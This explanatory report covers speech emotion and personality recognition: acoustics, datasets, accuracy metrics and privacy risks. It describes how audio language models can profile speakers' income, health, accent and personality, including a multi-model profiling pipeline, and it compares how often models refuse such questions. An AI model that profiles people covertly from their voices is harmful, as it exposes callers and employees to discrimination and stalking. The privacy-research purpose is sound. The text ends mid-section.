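# Inferring Personality and Emotion from Recorded Speech: Privacy Risks, Misuse and Protections

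## What does a voice recording carry besides the words?

Speech emotion recognition software assigns an emotion label or score to a stretch of speech. Related programs estimate a speaker's personality, age or health. Some work from a transcript, some from the sound, and many from both. The sound-based ones depend largely on prosody, which is the pitch, loudness, rhythm and pauses of speech. Privacy researchers use the term "attribute inference" for deducing a personal characteristic that the speaker did not state.

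If a customer rings a shop about a late parcel, a transcript of the recorded call would hold a name, an order number, a complaint, and the agent's apology and new delivery date. According to *Security and privacy in speech technology*, an Aalto University textbook chapter for engineering students, the sound can also carry each speaker's gender, age, body size and emotional state, signs of tiredness, intoxication or illness, and hints of ethnic and geographic background. It can also show how familiar the speakers are with each other and which of them leads. A program might therefore label the caller as an angry woman in her sixties with a cold, and the agent as a tired, agreeable young man.

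The agent has more at stake than the caller, who may ring once a year, because the agent talks for hours a day and his employer keeps the recordings. *Paralinguistic speech processing*, another chapter of the same Aalto University textbook, notes that a system that follows one person over a long period is likely to detect changes in the voice more accurately, because it can adapt to that speaker.

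### How the body shapes the sound

When a person speaks, air from the lungs pushes apart the vocal folds, two bands of tissue in the larynx. As the air rushes through the gap, the pressure there drops and the folds close again. Aalto University's *Speech production and acoustic properties* says the rate of this cycle depends on the tension of the folds, their length and mass, and the difference in air pressure above and below them. Listeners hear the rate as pitch. A speaker can change tension and pressure at will, but length and mass are related to body size, which is why children and women have higher voices on average than men.

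Above the vocal folds, the throat, mouth and nose form a tube that strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. These resonances give the voice its timbre, or tone colour, and the speaker shifts them with the jaw, lips and tongue to produce different vowels. Breathing, the vocal folds and the tube all play a major part in loudness (*Respiratory kinematics and the regulation of subglottic pressure*). Timing depends on the brain as well as the muscles. A speaker who is busy with a second demanding task, or whose memory is failing, has less capacity for planning sentences, and this changes their speech.

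Temporary states and lasting traits affect these same parts. Emotional arousal can tense the muscles of speech and raise the air pressure below the larynx, which affects loudness and pitch, according to *Emotional and Interactional Prosody across Animal Communication Systems*. A cold coats the vocal tract with mucus and can keep the soft palate from closing, which makes the voice sound nasal. Parkinson's disease makes speech less fluent and less clear as it advances, and ageing changes the vocal folds over decades. Aalto University uses the usual division, classing emotion, fatigue and a cold as states, and age, dialect and personality as traits.

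This makes speech hard for a program to score, because many causes affect the same few features of the voice. A pitch of 220 cycles per second might come from a calm woman or an agitated man. Speakers also change their voices on purpose. Companies train agents to sound polite, for example, and polite speech sounds different from one language to another. Song, Kim and Park (2023) recount in *Acoustic correlates of perceived personality from Korean utterances* that Korean speakers lower their pitch and slow down to sound polite, whereas researchers have reported a higher pitch for polite speech in other languages.

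### Categories and dimensions of emotion

Before software can score an emotion, someone has to choose whether to describe it as a category, such as anger, sadness, happiness or fear, or as a position on a few scales, which researchers call dimensions. The arousal scale runs from calm to activated, and the valence scale from unpleasant to pleasant. Many datasets add dominance, which runs from weak to strong. Anger and joy are close in arousal but far apart in valence.

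The sound of a voice shows arousal more clearly than valence. Angry speech is typically louder, higher-pitched and faster, and sad speech quieter, lower and slower, although *The effects of vocal emotions and emotional context on the neural tracking* points out that anger can also be slow. Joy shares much of anger's acoustic profile. *Good vibrations*, a review of positive emotions, found joy and amusement higher-pitched and louder than pleasure and contentment, so even pleasant feelings sound different depending on arousal. Consistent with this, *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* reports that arousal has been the easiest property to detect from acoustics. A caller who talks loudly and fast may be furious that a parcel is late or delighted that it has just arrived, and the words would usually show which.

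MSP-Podcast, a very large collection of English podcast clips that many researchers use for training and testing, has labels of both kinds. Version 2.0 holds 267,905 clips from 3,641 speakers, according to *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026). At least five people rate each clip. Each rater picks a main emotion from nine options, including "neutral" and "other", and can add secondary ones, such as frustrated or disappointed, from a list of 17 (*Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition*, 2025). Raters also score arousal, valence and dominance from one to seven, and the averages become the clip's official scores.

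### What counts as the right answer

Those labels, like most used in training, record perceived emotion, which is what listeners judge the speaker to feel. According to Aalto University, there is no direct way to measure felt emotion, the emotion the speaker actually has. Researchers can ask actors to perform a given emotion, which fixes the intended label, but acted speech may be less varied than natural speech.

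The listeners often disagree. *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* measures this with normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone picks the same emotion and 1 when the votes spread evenly over all the options. In the training portion of MSP-Podcast, 20.4% of clips score above 0.6, as do 33.5% in one of the two test portions. Five listeners who split two, one, one and one over four of the nine emotions produce a value of about 0.61, and a clip like that hardly has a right answer for software to find.

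Personality has a similar fork. The standard model in personality research is the Big Five, which describes a person by five scores:

- openness (imagination, artistic interests)
- conscientiousness (thoroughness as against laziness)
- extraversion (sociability as against reserve)
- agreeableness (trust as against fault-finding)
- neuroticism (a tendency to nervousness and stress)

Speakers can rate their own personality on a questionnaire (self-rated), or people who hear them, often strangers, can rate it (observer-rated). Both groups can use the same questions. For example, the ten-item form that Song and colleagues used includes statements such as "gets nervous easily", and a person can rate how well each one describes herself or a voice on a recording.

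Their experiment resembles the parcel call. Thirty Korean speakers played customer-service agents on the phone and answered questions about opening hours, parking and deliveries. Thirty other people listened to 200 of the utterances and rated the speakers on the Big Five. Some cues affected the ratings only when the speaker was a woman. Women whose resonances suggested a larger body were rated more extraverted and open, and women whose voices were neither breathy nor creaky were rated more conscientious and more neurotic. The researchers think these biases likely reflect South Korean stereotypes about gender and occupation. If so, a program that learns from such ratings could predict the ratings very well while reproducing the stereotypes.

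Observer ratings of personality also vary with the situation. *Assessment of Personality Dimensions Across Situations Using Conversational Speech* (Zhang, Muralidhar and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier software for treating personality as fixed, when psychologists have shown that the same person can come across differently in different settings. An agent's score from a week of handling complaints may not match the score his friends would give him.

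### How researchers measure success

Accuracy is the share of clips for which the program's label matches the reference label. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose a test has 1,000 clips, of which 700 are neutral and 100 each are angry, sad and happy. A program that labels every clip "neutral" has an accuracy of 70% without analysing the sound.

Unweighted average recall exposes the trick. It takes the share of each class that the program recognises correctly and averages those shares, so that rare and common classes count equally:

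$$\text{UAR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{c_k}{n_k}$$

Here *K* is the number of emotions, *n* is the number of clips with a given emotion, and *c* is the number of those clips that the program labels correctly. The always-neutral program recognises all the neutral clips and none of the others, so its score is (100 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 25%, no better than picking at random. Another program that recognises 60% of the clips for each emotion has a lower accuracy than the always-neutral program, at 60%, but is far more useful.

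Real collections are nearly as lopsided. *Investigating Affect Mining Techniques for Annotation Sample Selection* (2025) presents a Finnish corpus of 12,000 clips, 7,178 of which have neutral valence. A classifier that always answered "neutral" would have 60% accuracy and an unweighted average recall of 33% over the three valence classes.

For scores on a scale, such as arousal or extraversion, researchers often report a correlation instead. It is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, 0 when they have no straight-line relation and −1 when one falls in a straight line as the other rises. Its square gives the share of the variance in one score that the other accounts for. *Feasibility of Big Data Analytics to Assess Personality Based on Voice Analysis* summarises work by Marrero and colleagues in which vocal features accounted for about 10% of the variance in self-rated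 personality, a correlation of about 0.32. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a speaker whom such a program places above average is above average about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A company could use such a program to sort thousands of callers into slightly different groups, but the result would be a poor reason to turn down an individual applicant.

### The range of possible inferences

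*Privacy Implications of Voice and Speech Analysis* (Kröger, Lutz and Raschke, 2020) reviews findings from several disciplines on what recorded speech can disclose. Besides emotion and personality, it lists the speaker's identity, age, gender, physical traits, geographical origin and health, as well as how drunk or sleepy the speaker is. Some speech patterns also reflect socioeconomic status. The paper argues that public debate about microphones had largely overlooked such inferences.

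Kröger, Gellrich and colleagues (2022), in *Personal information inference from voice recordings*, report that hesitations, speech errors and rhythm helped researchers tell drunk speakers from sober ones, with up to 91% accuracy in a research competition, and that features of vocal energy gave a speaker's age to within 4.7 years on average. As in the neutral-clip example, the 91% is hard to judge without knowing how many of the speakers were drunk. They warn that such results come from particular groups and set-ups, often in a laboratory, and may not carry over to everyday life. They also argue that large companies have more data and skill than academics, so actual capability probably exceeds what has been published. That is plausible, though outsiders have no good way to check it. Most of the 683 UK residents they surveyed had rarely or never thought about the possibility of such inferences.

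The gap between a research finding and a dependable test is easiest to see in health. *The Human Voice as a Digital Health Solution Leveraging Artificial Intelligence* (Muddaloor, Baraskar and colleagues, 2025) reviews voice studies of Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease, heart failure and many other conditions, but notes that neither the US Food and Drug Administration nor the European Medicines Agency had approved any vocal biomarker (a measurement of the voice that indicates disease).

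Inferring a speaker's attributes no longer requires a purpose-built program. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 audio language models, which are general-purpose models that can answer questions about sound, on eight attributes using about 22,000 clips, mainly from public lectures. The nine open-source models identified gender correctly 93% of the time on average. They averaged 43% on health, 26% on income and 15% on education, although the best of them reached 61% on income and 58% on education. These wide differences may partly reflect how each model tends to guess. Accuracy fell below chance when the models were given only transcripts, which suggests that the useful signal was in the sound. It may also mean that the models often gave no usable answer without audio.

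### Exposure and misjudgement

Inference from a voice can harm the speaker through exposure, when a correct inference reveals something private, or through misjudgement, when a wrong one leads to unfair treatment. Aalto University gives a hypothetical example of each. An insurer might refuse a policy because of information it covertly extracted from speech, or a voice assistant might wrongly detect Alzheimer's disease and cause needless suffering. *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing* (Bäckström, Nguyen and Rech, 2025) also lists price gouging and stalking among the threats from speech technology.

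Amazon's Halo, a fitness band that described its wearers' tone of voice to them, misjudged some speakers' emotions. Yeung, Iqbal and colleagues tested it with recordings of professional actors, women and men, conveying the same emotions. More than 75% of the words the Halo used for the men's emotions were positive, compared with fewer than half for the women's.

Better software would reduce errors like these, but it would also expose more people. Imagine 1,000 callers, 100 of whom are in distress. A weak program flags 60 of the 100 and also 180 of the 900 who are fine. A stronger one flags 90 of the 100 and only 45 of the 900. Total errors, including missed distressed callers, fall from 220 to 55, but the number of people whose distress the company correctly identifies rises from 60 to 90. A manager or insurer also has more reason to act on each flag, since two in three are now right instead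 of one in four. The agent on the line may have heard the distress anyway, but storing a score lets people who were not on the call learn of it too.

Whether more training reduces misjudgements depends on what the reference labels record. If they record the emotion listeners perceived, a program could match every label and still be wrong about a caller who sounds furious because she is hard of hearing. More training on the same labels would bring the program's judgements closer to those of the listeners, who also misjudged her.

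## How does software score emotion and personality from speech?

A purpose-built system scores a clip in four steps. It cuts the sound into short frames, measures each frame, summarises the measurements over the whole clip, and feeds the summary into a model trained on labelled speech. Suppose the clip is ten seconds of the caller with the late parcel saying that she has waited in since eight o'clock and nobody has told her anything.

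### From sound to numbers

A digital recording is a long list of air-pressure readings. At 16,000 readings a second, a common rate for speech software, the ten-second clip holds 160,000 numbers. A voice changes too fast for one measurement of the whole list to be much use, so the program slides a short window along it. The window typically covers 25 milliseconds (400 readings) and moves 10 milliseconds (160 readings) at a time, so neighbouring frames overlap. The number of frames is

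$$L = \left\lfloor \frac{T - N_w}{N_h} \right\rfloor + 1$$

where *T* is the number of readings in the clip, *N<sub>w</sub>* the number in a frame and *N<sub>h</sub>* the number in a step. For this clip, (160,000 − 400) / 160 is 997.5, which rounds down to 997, and adding one gives 998 frames.

The program then measures each frame. In older systems, researchers choose the measures by hand, such as pitch and loudness. Another common set, mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, describes how the sound's energy is spread across low and high frequencies, on a scale that approximates human hearing, and so captures much of the timbre. In *A Review of Speech-centric Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Feng, Hebbar and colleagues (2023) recount that emotion recognition long relied on simple statistics of features such as pitch and intensity, and that differences in the recording channel strongly affected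 these older systems. The same caller might get one score on a landline and another on a bad mobile connection.

Newer systems use learned embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces to summarise a piece of sound. A widely used network, wav2vec 2.0, is trained on unlabelled speech to identify hidden stretches of the audio. It then turns each frame of a new clip into several hundred numbers. No single number represents pitch or loudness alone, but together they capture a good deal about the voice and the words.

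Training a network on ordinary speech first helps because labelled emotional speech is scarce. IEMOCAP, one of the most used emotion datasets, has 12 hours of speech from ten actors, according to Feng and colleagues, whereas LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, has 1,000 hours. The network then needs the labelled clips only for the last step of training. The drawback is that nobody can easily tell which property of the voice produced a given score.

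### From numbers to a score

If each frame has 20 measurements, the clip is a table of 998 rows and 20 columns. Another clip might have 300 rows, but a simple classifier takes inputs of a fixed size. The usual solution is pooling, which summarises each column over time. Averaging each column gives 20 numbers for a clip of any length, and adding a measure of spread for each column makes 40.

Averages discard the order of events. A caller who starts furious and ends calm can have the same averages as one who does the reverse, although a manager would judge the two calls very differently. Some networks preserve the order by processing the frames in sequence.

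The classifier multiplies the pooled numbers by weights that it learned in training, which gives a raw score *z* for each emotion. It then converts the raw scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the caller's raw scores are 2.0 for anger, 1.2 for joy, 0.5 for neutral and −1.0 for sadness. These convert to probabilities of 58%, 26%, 13% and 3%, and a manager's screen may show only "angry". If the program is well calibrated, about 58% of clips with this result have the label "angry", which in most datasets records what listeners thought. The 58% does not measure how angry the caller is.

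For a scale such as arousal or extraversion, the system is the same except that the last step is a regression, which outputs a single number, such as 5.6 out of 7. In training, the program scores thousands of labelled clips, compares its output with the labels and adjusts its weights to reduce the error. A developer can build a personality scorer by replacing the emotion labels with strangers' ratings of extraversion. The scorer then predicts how extraverted the caller sounds to strangers, even if the product's name implies that it measures the caller's actual personality.

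### Where the words come in

Many systems also use speech recognition to transcribe the clip, then score the transcript. Commercial products often call the result sentiment analysis, which means scoring speech or its transcript as positive or negative. Some products use tone, some use words and some use both, so two products can give the same recording opposite scores.

If the agent tells the caller that her parcel will take another week, she might reply in a flat voice, "Oh, brilliant, thank you so much." A text model might give this a 90% chance of being positive, and a sound model 20%. A system that averages the two gets 55%, or mild satisfaction, and misses the sarcasm. A system that combines the words and the sound before the final step could learn that warm words in a flat voice often signal sarcasm, but only if its training data contain enough correctly labelled examples.

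Conversations also offer a third kind of evidence, which is who talks when. Inoue, Wang and Li (2025), in *PersonaTAB*, used it to score the Big Five for 190 speakers in 95 recorded phone calls. They trained no new model. Instead, they assembled a written description of each speaker from existing tools:

- A speech recognition program transcribed the call and timed every word. A silence of 700 milliseconds ended a turn.
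- A laughter detector marked where each person laughed.
- OpenAI's language model GPT-4o separated short signs of listening, such as "wow" or "I see", from failed attempts to interrupt.
- Text classifiers labelled the emotion and sentiment of each remark from its words.

The researchers then gave GPT-4o the description, with 20 sample remarks, and asked how well each trait fitted the speaker. The description used phrases such as "very frequent" instead of numbers because they had found that the model was poor at judging whether a count was high or low.

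The scores had an average correlation of 0.18 with listeners' ratings, which is about 3% of the variance. The correlation was 0.17 with the sample remarks alone and 0.01 with only the statistics on laughter and turn-taking, so almost all of the predictive power came from the words. The system did not use pitch or loudness directly. A vendor could truthfully say that such a system analyses recorded calls, which might lead a buyer to think, wrongly, that it analyses voices.

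### Audio language models

An audio language model takes the recording and a written question together. As Wang and colleagues explain in their paper on the HearSay benchmark, one component converts the frames of sound into lists of numbers, and another does the same for the words of the question. The model places the two sequences end to end:

$$Z = [\phi_a(x_a) \parallel \phi_t(x_t)]$$

Here *x<sub>a</sub>* is the sound, *x<sub>t</sub>* is the question, and each *φ* is a conversion into numbers. The model generates its answer from the combined sequence *Z* one fragment at a time, as a chatbot does. The user can ask about income instead of age by changing a word in the question, whereas the developer of a purpose-built system would need new labelled clips and another round of training to make the same change.

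Models with access to the sound don't always use it well. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models tended to answer "neutral" when the words gave no hint of emotion, and scored close to chance when tone was the only clue. In the paper's own test, the best of eight models recognised an angry voice speaking harmless words 64% of the time, compared with 91% for people.

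The larger change is that more people can now attempt such profiling. In *The Man Behind the Sound*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) note that older methods typically needed extensive training on large, often labelled datasets, which made attacks hard to carry out. In a pilot study, they gave Qwen2-Audio, an open model, typed requests such as "Please infer the age of the speaker in the audio." It chose the right age group 68% of the time and the right accent 40% of the time, compared with 17% and 5% for random guessing. The model has about eight billion parameters, few enough to run on one good graphics card. A suspicious employer or a stalker could try this without any training in machine learning.

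Judging whether the answer is right still takes skill, and a fluent explanation can make it harder. In one example from the same study, Qwen2-Audio correctly identified a Scottish accent. When also asked for its reasoning, it labeled the accent "American" and listed supposed features of the speaker's pronunciation. Most of the models were less accurate when prompted to explain their answers. In *HearSay*, however, step-by-step reasoning improved the answers of Qwen3-Omni-Flash, a strong model, on accent, income and education, but worsened those of some other models.

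### What the models can infer

*HearSay*, published in January 2026, is the broadest test of such inferences among these studies, although it covers neither emotion nor personality. The researchers took most labels for its 22,064 clips from speakers' official biographies and public records, and used existing datasets for weight, health and some of the ages. They told the 13 models to judge only the sound of the voice and ignore the words. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, marked the answers and counted each refusal as wrong.

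| Attribute | Accuracy, average of nine open-source models | Accuracy, best of all 13 models | Refusals, average of nine open-source models | Refusals, GPT-4o-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 93% | 96% | 1% | 63% |
| Health | 43% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Age | 31% | 50% | 1% | 26% |
| Social class | 27% | 47% | 5% | 49% |
| Income | 26% | 61% | 20% | 94% |
| Accent | 26% | 54% | 0% | 54% |
| Weight | 25% | 44% | 11% | 100% |
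| Education | 15% | 58% | 5% | 65% |

Gender is the only trait that looks easy to infer. Random guessing would score 50% on gender and health, 33% on income and social class, and 25% on education and weight. The average open-source model therefore did no better than chance on weight, and worse than chance on health, income, social class and education. Refusals explain some of the shortfall on income but little of it on education. The wording of the task may explain more, because the published prompt does not list the possible answers. A reply such as "upper-middle income" could count as wrong when the label was "high".

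The best results are more worrying for privacy. Qwen3-Omni-Flash scored highest on income and education, both far above chance, while transcripts alone gave results below chance. But picking the best of 13 models for each attribute also selects for luck. MERaLION came second on income with 52%, but the researchers found that weaker models, including this one, gave much the same spread of answers with or without sound, so its usual answer may have happened to match the labels.

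Even the best model did slightly worse than a coin toss at judging health. The health clips were coughs, laughs, sighs and throat-clearing, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model could detect illness in the caller's speech.

Some of the models' explanations are class stereotypes. In one answer, a model put a speaker in the low-income group because of a rough, strained voice and unpolished delivery. Another answer cited a polished tone and precise diction as signs of high income. A model that relies on such cues could classify a wealthy speaker with a sore throat as low-income.

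*VoxSafeBench* reused 2,345 of the HearSay clips to test eight models, including newer ones, on five of the attributes. It left refusals out of the accuracy figures, which makes the comparison with chance fairer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash correctly classified income as low, middle or high 52% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing. On health, every model again did worse than chance.

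### Building a full profile

While HearSay tests for one attribute from one clip, *The Man Behind the Sound* tries to profile a person from several clips, covering 12 attributes that include personality, health, occupation and marital status. No suitable dataset of real people existed, so the researchers made two substitutes.

The first has 80 invented people. Experts searched sound libraries for recordings typical of each attribute and randomly assigned the recordings to voices from a public dataset, using voice conversion to keep each person's voice consistent. The second has 40 characters from six American television dramas. The researchers chose series that premiered after September 2024 so that the characters could not have been in most of the models' training data.

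Their system, Gifts, pairs an audio language model with a stronger text model. In the main experiments these were Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To infer the caller's social class, for example, the system would work as follows:

1. Claude receives a transcript and a description of the sounds, and writes advice on what to listen for.
2. Gemini listens to the clip and gives a first answer.
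3. Claude writes short questions that would support the answer if true, and Gemini replies "true", "false" or "uncertain" to each.
4. Claude decides whether the answer is reasonable. If it is not, Gemini tries once more and Claude picks the better of the two.
5. Claude combines the results from all the clips of the same person.

Gifts scored an average of 87 out of 100 on the 80 invented people, compared with 77 for Gemini alone and 70 for Claude working from transcripts and descriptions. Sound made a large difference for accent and health. For personality, Gemini and Claude each scored about 67, and together they scored 75.

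These scores are not percentages of correct answers, because they include partial credit for near misses on age and income, and another language model graded the personality descriptions by their similarity to the labels. The pilot study's "personality" figures, which reach 90.5%, measure how well models recognised emotions performed by actors. The invented people are also easier to profile than real ones, because the experts chose clips that suggested the right answer. A real caller's background noise might include misleading sounds, such as a neighbour's baby or a television.

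Fifty human volunteers profiled three of the invented people and averaged 67, against 90 for Gifts. They took about 35 minutes, while Gifts took 8. The difference in time is more convincing than the difference in scores, because three profiles are very few and half of the volunteers described their English as intermediate or below, which could have hurt them on accent and personality. A program can also repeat the job for every call in an archive, which would be too expensive for an employer to have people do.

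When the models' estimates of income or social class were wrong, they were too high more than 90% of the time. A shop that used these estimates to set prices would tend to overcharge.

The researchers tried two defences. In the first, they placed examples with deliberately wrong labels in the model's instructions, which cut Gifts's score from 87 to 58. Only someone who controls those instructions, such as the company that runs the model, can do this. In the second, they added white noise and noise built from speech sounds to the recording, and the score fell to 46. This noise is meant to stop people as well as models from understanding the speech, so it could protect a private conversation from a hidden microphone but would also make a call about a parcel hard to understand.

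### When models refuse

A developer can also train a model to decline such questions, but results so far vary widely. In *VoxSafeBench*, refusal rates across the five attributes ranged from 0.1% for Xiaomi's Mimo-Audio to 45% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer and generally stronger model, refused 4%. GPT-4o-Audio refused 98% of questions about income and 92% about weight, but only 11% about health.

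Refusal rates can also differ between tests and model versions. GPT-4o-Audio refused 65% of the education questions in HearSay and 21% in VoxSafeBench. HearSay's appendix lists a smaller "mini" version, so the two teams may have tested different models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 61% and 46% of income questions in HearSay, while the Gemini 3 versions refused 0.2% and 3% in VoxSafeBench. The set-ups differed, so these results do not prove that Google relaxed its safeguards, but they give no sign that newer models are more careful. OpenAI retired GPT-4o-Audio, the model that refused most, before VoxSafeBench's follow-up tests.

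Outsiders are unlikely to find out why the models differ, because developers do not publish what their safety training data contain. *The Man Behind the Sound* points out that legitimate tasks, such as recognising a speaker, depend on some of the same vocal features as profiling, so training a model to refuse can make it worse at those tasks. The paper suggests screening the written question for attempts at profiling, which would not affect the model's ability to process speech.

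A business that builds a product on someone else's model can add its own instruction. *HearSay* tested a short instruction to respect privacy and avoid speculative inferences about sensitive attributes. Across six models, the average refusal rate rose from 28% to almost 100% for income and from 5% to 58% for education. It stayed at about 1% for gender, the attribute that the models infer most accurately.

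The note also works only if the person who writes the instructions includes it. The parcel company could add it to its customer-service assistant, but a manager who wanted to profile callers could leave it out. A developer can at least monitor requests to a hosted model and close accounts, but cannot see what people ask an open model once they have downloaded it.

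## How accurately can emotion be inferred from speech?

In a 2025 contest on natural speech, the winning system chose from eight emotions and agreed with human listeners 43% of the time. On some collections of acted speech, programs score above 90%. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the dataset, the number of emotions and the score expected from guessing.

Many recent studies report macro-F1, which penalises a program for false alarms as well as for misses. The F1 for one emotion *k* is

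$$F_k = \frac{2P_kR_k}{P_k+R_k}$$

If the emotion is fear, precision (*P*) is the share of the program's "fear" labels that are right, and recall (*R*) is the share of fearful clips that it finds. A program that labels 100 clips as fear, 40 of them correctly, and misses another 40 fearful clips has a precision of 40%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of 0.44. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the emotions. With *K* emotions, random guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 1/*K*, or less when some emotions are rare.

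### Acted and natural speech

*VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen2-Audio on 35 emotion datasets and tested it on each. The model averaged a macro-F1 of 0.66 on the 28 acted datasets and 0.40 on the other seven. It scored 0.91 on CREMA-D, in which 91 actors perform six emotions. On MSP-Podcast, which has eight emotions, it stayed below 0.40, although that dataset has nearly 30 times as many clips as CREMA-D.

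The comparison between acted and natural speech is imperfect because most acted datasets are labelled with the intended emotion, while the natural ones are labelled with the perceived emotion. Qwen2-Audio's developers have not disclosed its training data, which may have included some of the test clips. An earlier specialist system scored 0.77 on CREMA-D. The "natural" group also includes MELD, a set of television clips that other researchers class as acted. Acted speech can also be hard to classify, and the fine-tuned model scored only 0.30 on EMOVO, an acted Italian dataset with 588 clips.

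*The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Reddy Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 93 teams took the same test on natural speech, and reports that systems combining sound and text worked well. The test had 3,200 podcast clips from MSP-Podcast, 400 for each of eight emotions, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, which combined 14 models, most of which used both the sound and an automatic transcript. Its accuracy and macro-F1 were both 43%. The best team in a similar contest a year earlier had reached a macro-F1 of about 35%.

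Results from 2026 are in the same range. *Audio System One Model* (Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández et al., 2026) compared several kinds of system on 3,113 MSP-Podcast clips. The paper's own system, ASOM, which matches the sound against a written description of each emotion, scored 0.38, or 0.40 with a transcript. DeepSER, the design behind the 2025 winner, also scored 0.40. Because these clips differ from the challenge's test clips, the scores do not show whether systems have improved since 2025.

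| Speech | Dataset | Emotions | Random guessing | System | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acted | CREMA-D (English) | 6 | 0.17 | Qwen2-Audio, fine-tuned | 0.91 |
| Acted | IEMOCAP (English) | 4 | 0.25 or less | Qwen2-Audio, fine-tuned | 0.82 |
| Acted | EMOVO (Italian) | 7 | 0.14 | Qwen2-Audio, fine-tuned | 0.30 |
| Natural | BIIC-Podcast (Taiwanese Mandarin) | 8 | 0.13 or less | Qwen2-Audio, fine-tuned | 0.41 |
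| Natural | MSP-Podcast, 2025 challenge test | 8 | 0.13 | MEDUSA | 0.43 |
| Natural | MSP-Podcast, 3,113 clips | 8 | 0.13 or less | ASOM with transcript | 0.40 |
| Natural | MSP-Podcast, 3,113 clips | 8 | 0.13 or less | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, not fine-tuned | 0.31 |

Audio language models do worse when they haven't been trained for the task. The six that Bellver-Soler and colleagues tested scored between 0.16 and 0.31. A program that ignored the sound and gave every clip the same probabilities, based on how common each emotion is, would have matched the listeners' votes more closely than any of the six models' probabilities did. All six were open models with fewer than nine billion parameters, so the strongest commercial models may do better.

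The wording of the request also affects accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues told Qwen2-Audio, before any fine-tuning, to transcribe each CREMA-D clip before naming the emotion, its score fell from 0.66 to 0.20. The actors speak the same sentences in every emotion, so the words give no clue to the emotion, and transcribing them may have drawn the model's attention away from the voice. Two companies using the same model with different instructions could therefore get very different results from the same calls.

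### Why natural speech is harder

Actors tend to exaggerate emotion, while most ordinary talk has little obvious emotion. Busso, Lotfian and colleagues (2025), in *The MSP-Podcast Corpus*, expected most of their millions of podcast segments to be neutral, so they used emotion recognition software to find the more expressive ones. They skipped that step for one test portion, where listeners labelled 46% of the clips neutral. A standard model's macro-F1 was 0.21 on this portion, compared with 0.30 on the main one.

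The model's accuracy on the unselected speech was 28%. About 58% of the clips that listeners assigned one of the eight emotions were neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have been right about twice as often. It would also have missed every angry caller, which is why researchers train their models to detect the rarer emotions. That training also causes many false alarms on ordinary speech, which is most of what a call centre records.

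People also have mixed emotions. The caller with the late parcel may be annoyed with the courier, worried about a birthday and grateful to the agent within ten seconds. When Busso and colleagues let raters select every emotion they heard, raters most often added concern, amusement and frustration to the main emotion. None of these is among the eight emotions in the challenge.

Programs have few examples of the rare emotions to learn from. MSP-Podcast has 79,117 neutral clips and 1,943 fearful ones. Because of this imbalance, accuracy also depends on the mix of emotions in the test. *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that correctly classified 57% of the clips in the development set, where most clips are neutral, happy or angry. Always answering "neutral" would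 have scored 29% there. On the balanced challenge test, the system's macro-F1 was just above 0.41.

Background noise is a smaller problem in these tests than it would be in practice. Busso and colleagues removed clips with overlapping speakers, obvious music or a signal-to-noise ratio below 15 decibels, so the speech had to be at least about 32 times as powerful as the noise. This would have excluded a call from a noisy train platform, for example.

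### When listeners disagree

Researchers often measure agreement among raters with a statistic called kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is how often two raters agree, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the main emotion in MSP-Podcast, kappa is 0.41, and for the unselected portion it is 0.29. If raters choose each emotion about as often as it appears in the official labels, chance agreement is about 24%, and a kappa of 0.41 means two raters agree on roughly 55% of the clips.

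A program's accuracy can still exceed 55%, because the official label combines at least five votes and a program can match the group's choice more often than one listener matches another. But a second group of listeners would choose a different label for many of the clips, and no program could match both groups on those clips. A vendor that claims 95% accuracy on customer calls has probably used only a few broad categories, tested on acted speech or left out the difficult clips.

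The challenge's test left out difficult clips, those where no single emotion got the most votes. These make up 18% of MSP-Podcast (48,180 of 267,905 clips). A program that is right on 57% of the clips with an agreed emotion therefore matches the top-voted emotion on only about 47% of all clips. Call-centre software would normally score the clips without an agreed emotion too, and a manager would have no way to tell which they were.

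Agreement used to be even lower. *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) reports a kappa of 0.23 for an earlier release of MSP-Podcast, compared with 0.48 for the acted dataset IEMOCAP. Part of the problem was careless labelling. Busso and colleagues suspected that bots were doing some of the work on their crowdsourcing platform, discarded the labels of 430 workers and hired students instead. The students received weekly reports on their agreement with one another, and those with low agreement had to label practice clips and were then shown the other students' answers. This probably made them more careful, but it may also have taught them to answer like one another, which would raise kappa without bringing the labels closer to what the speakers felt.

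### Arousal, valence and the words

For scores on a scale, the usual measure is the concordance correlation coefficient:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2\sigma_{xy}}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+(\mu_x-\mu_y)^2}$$

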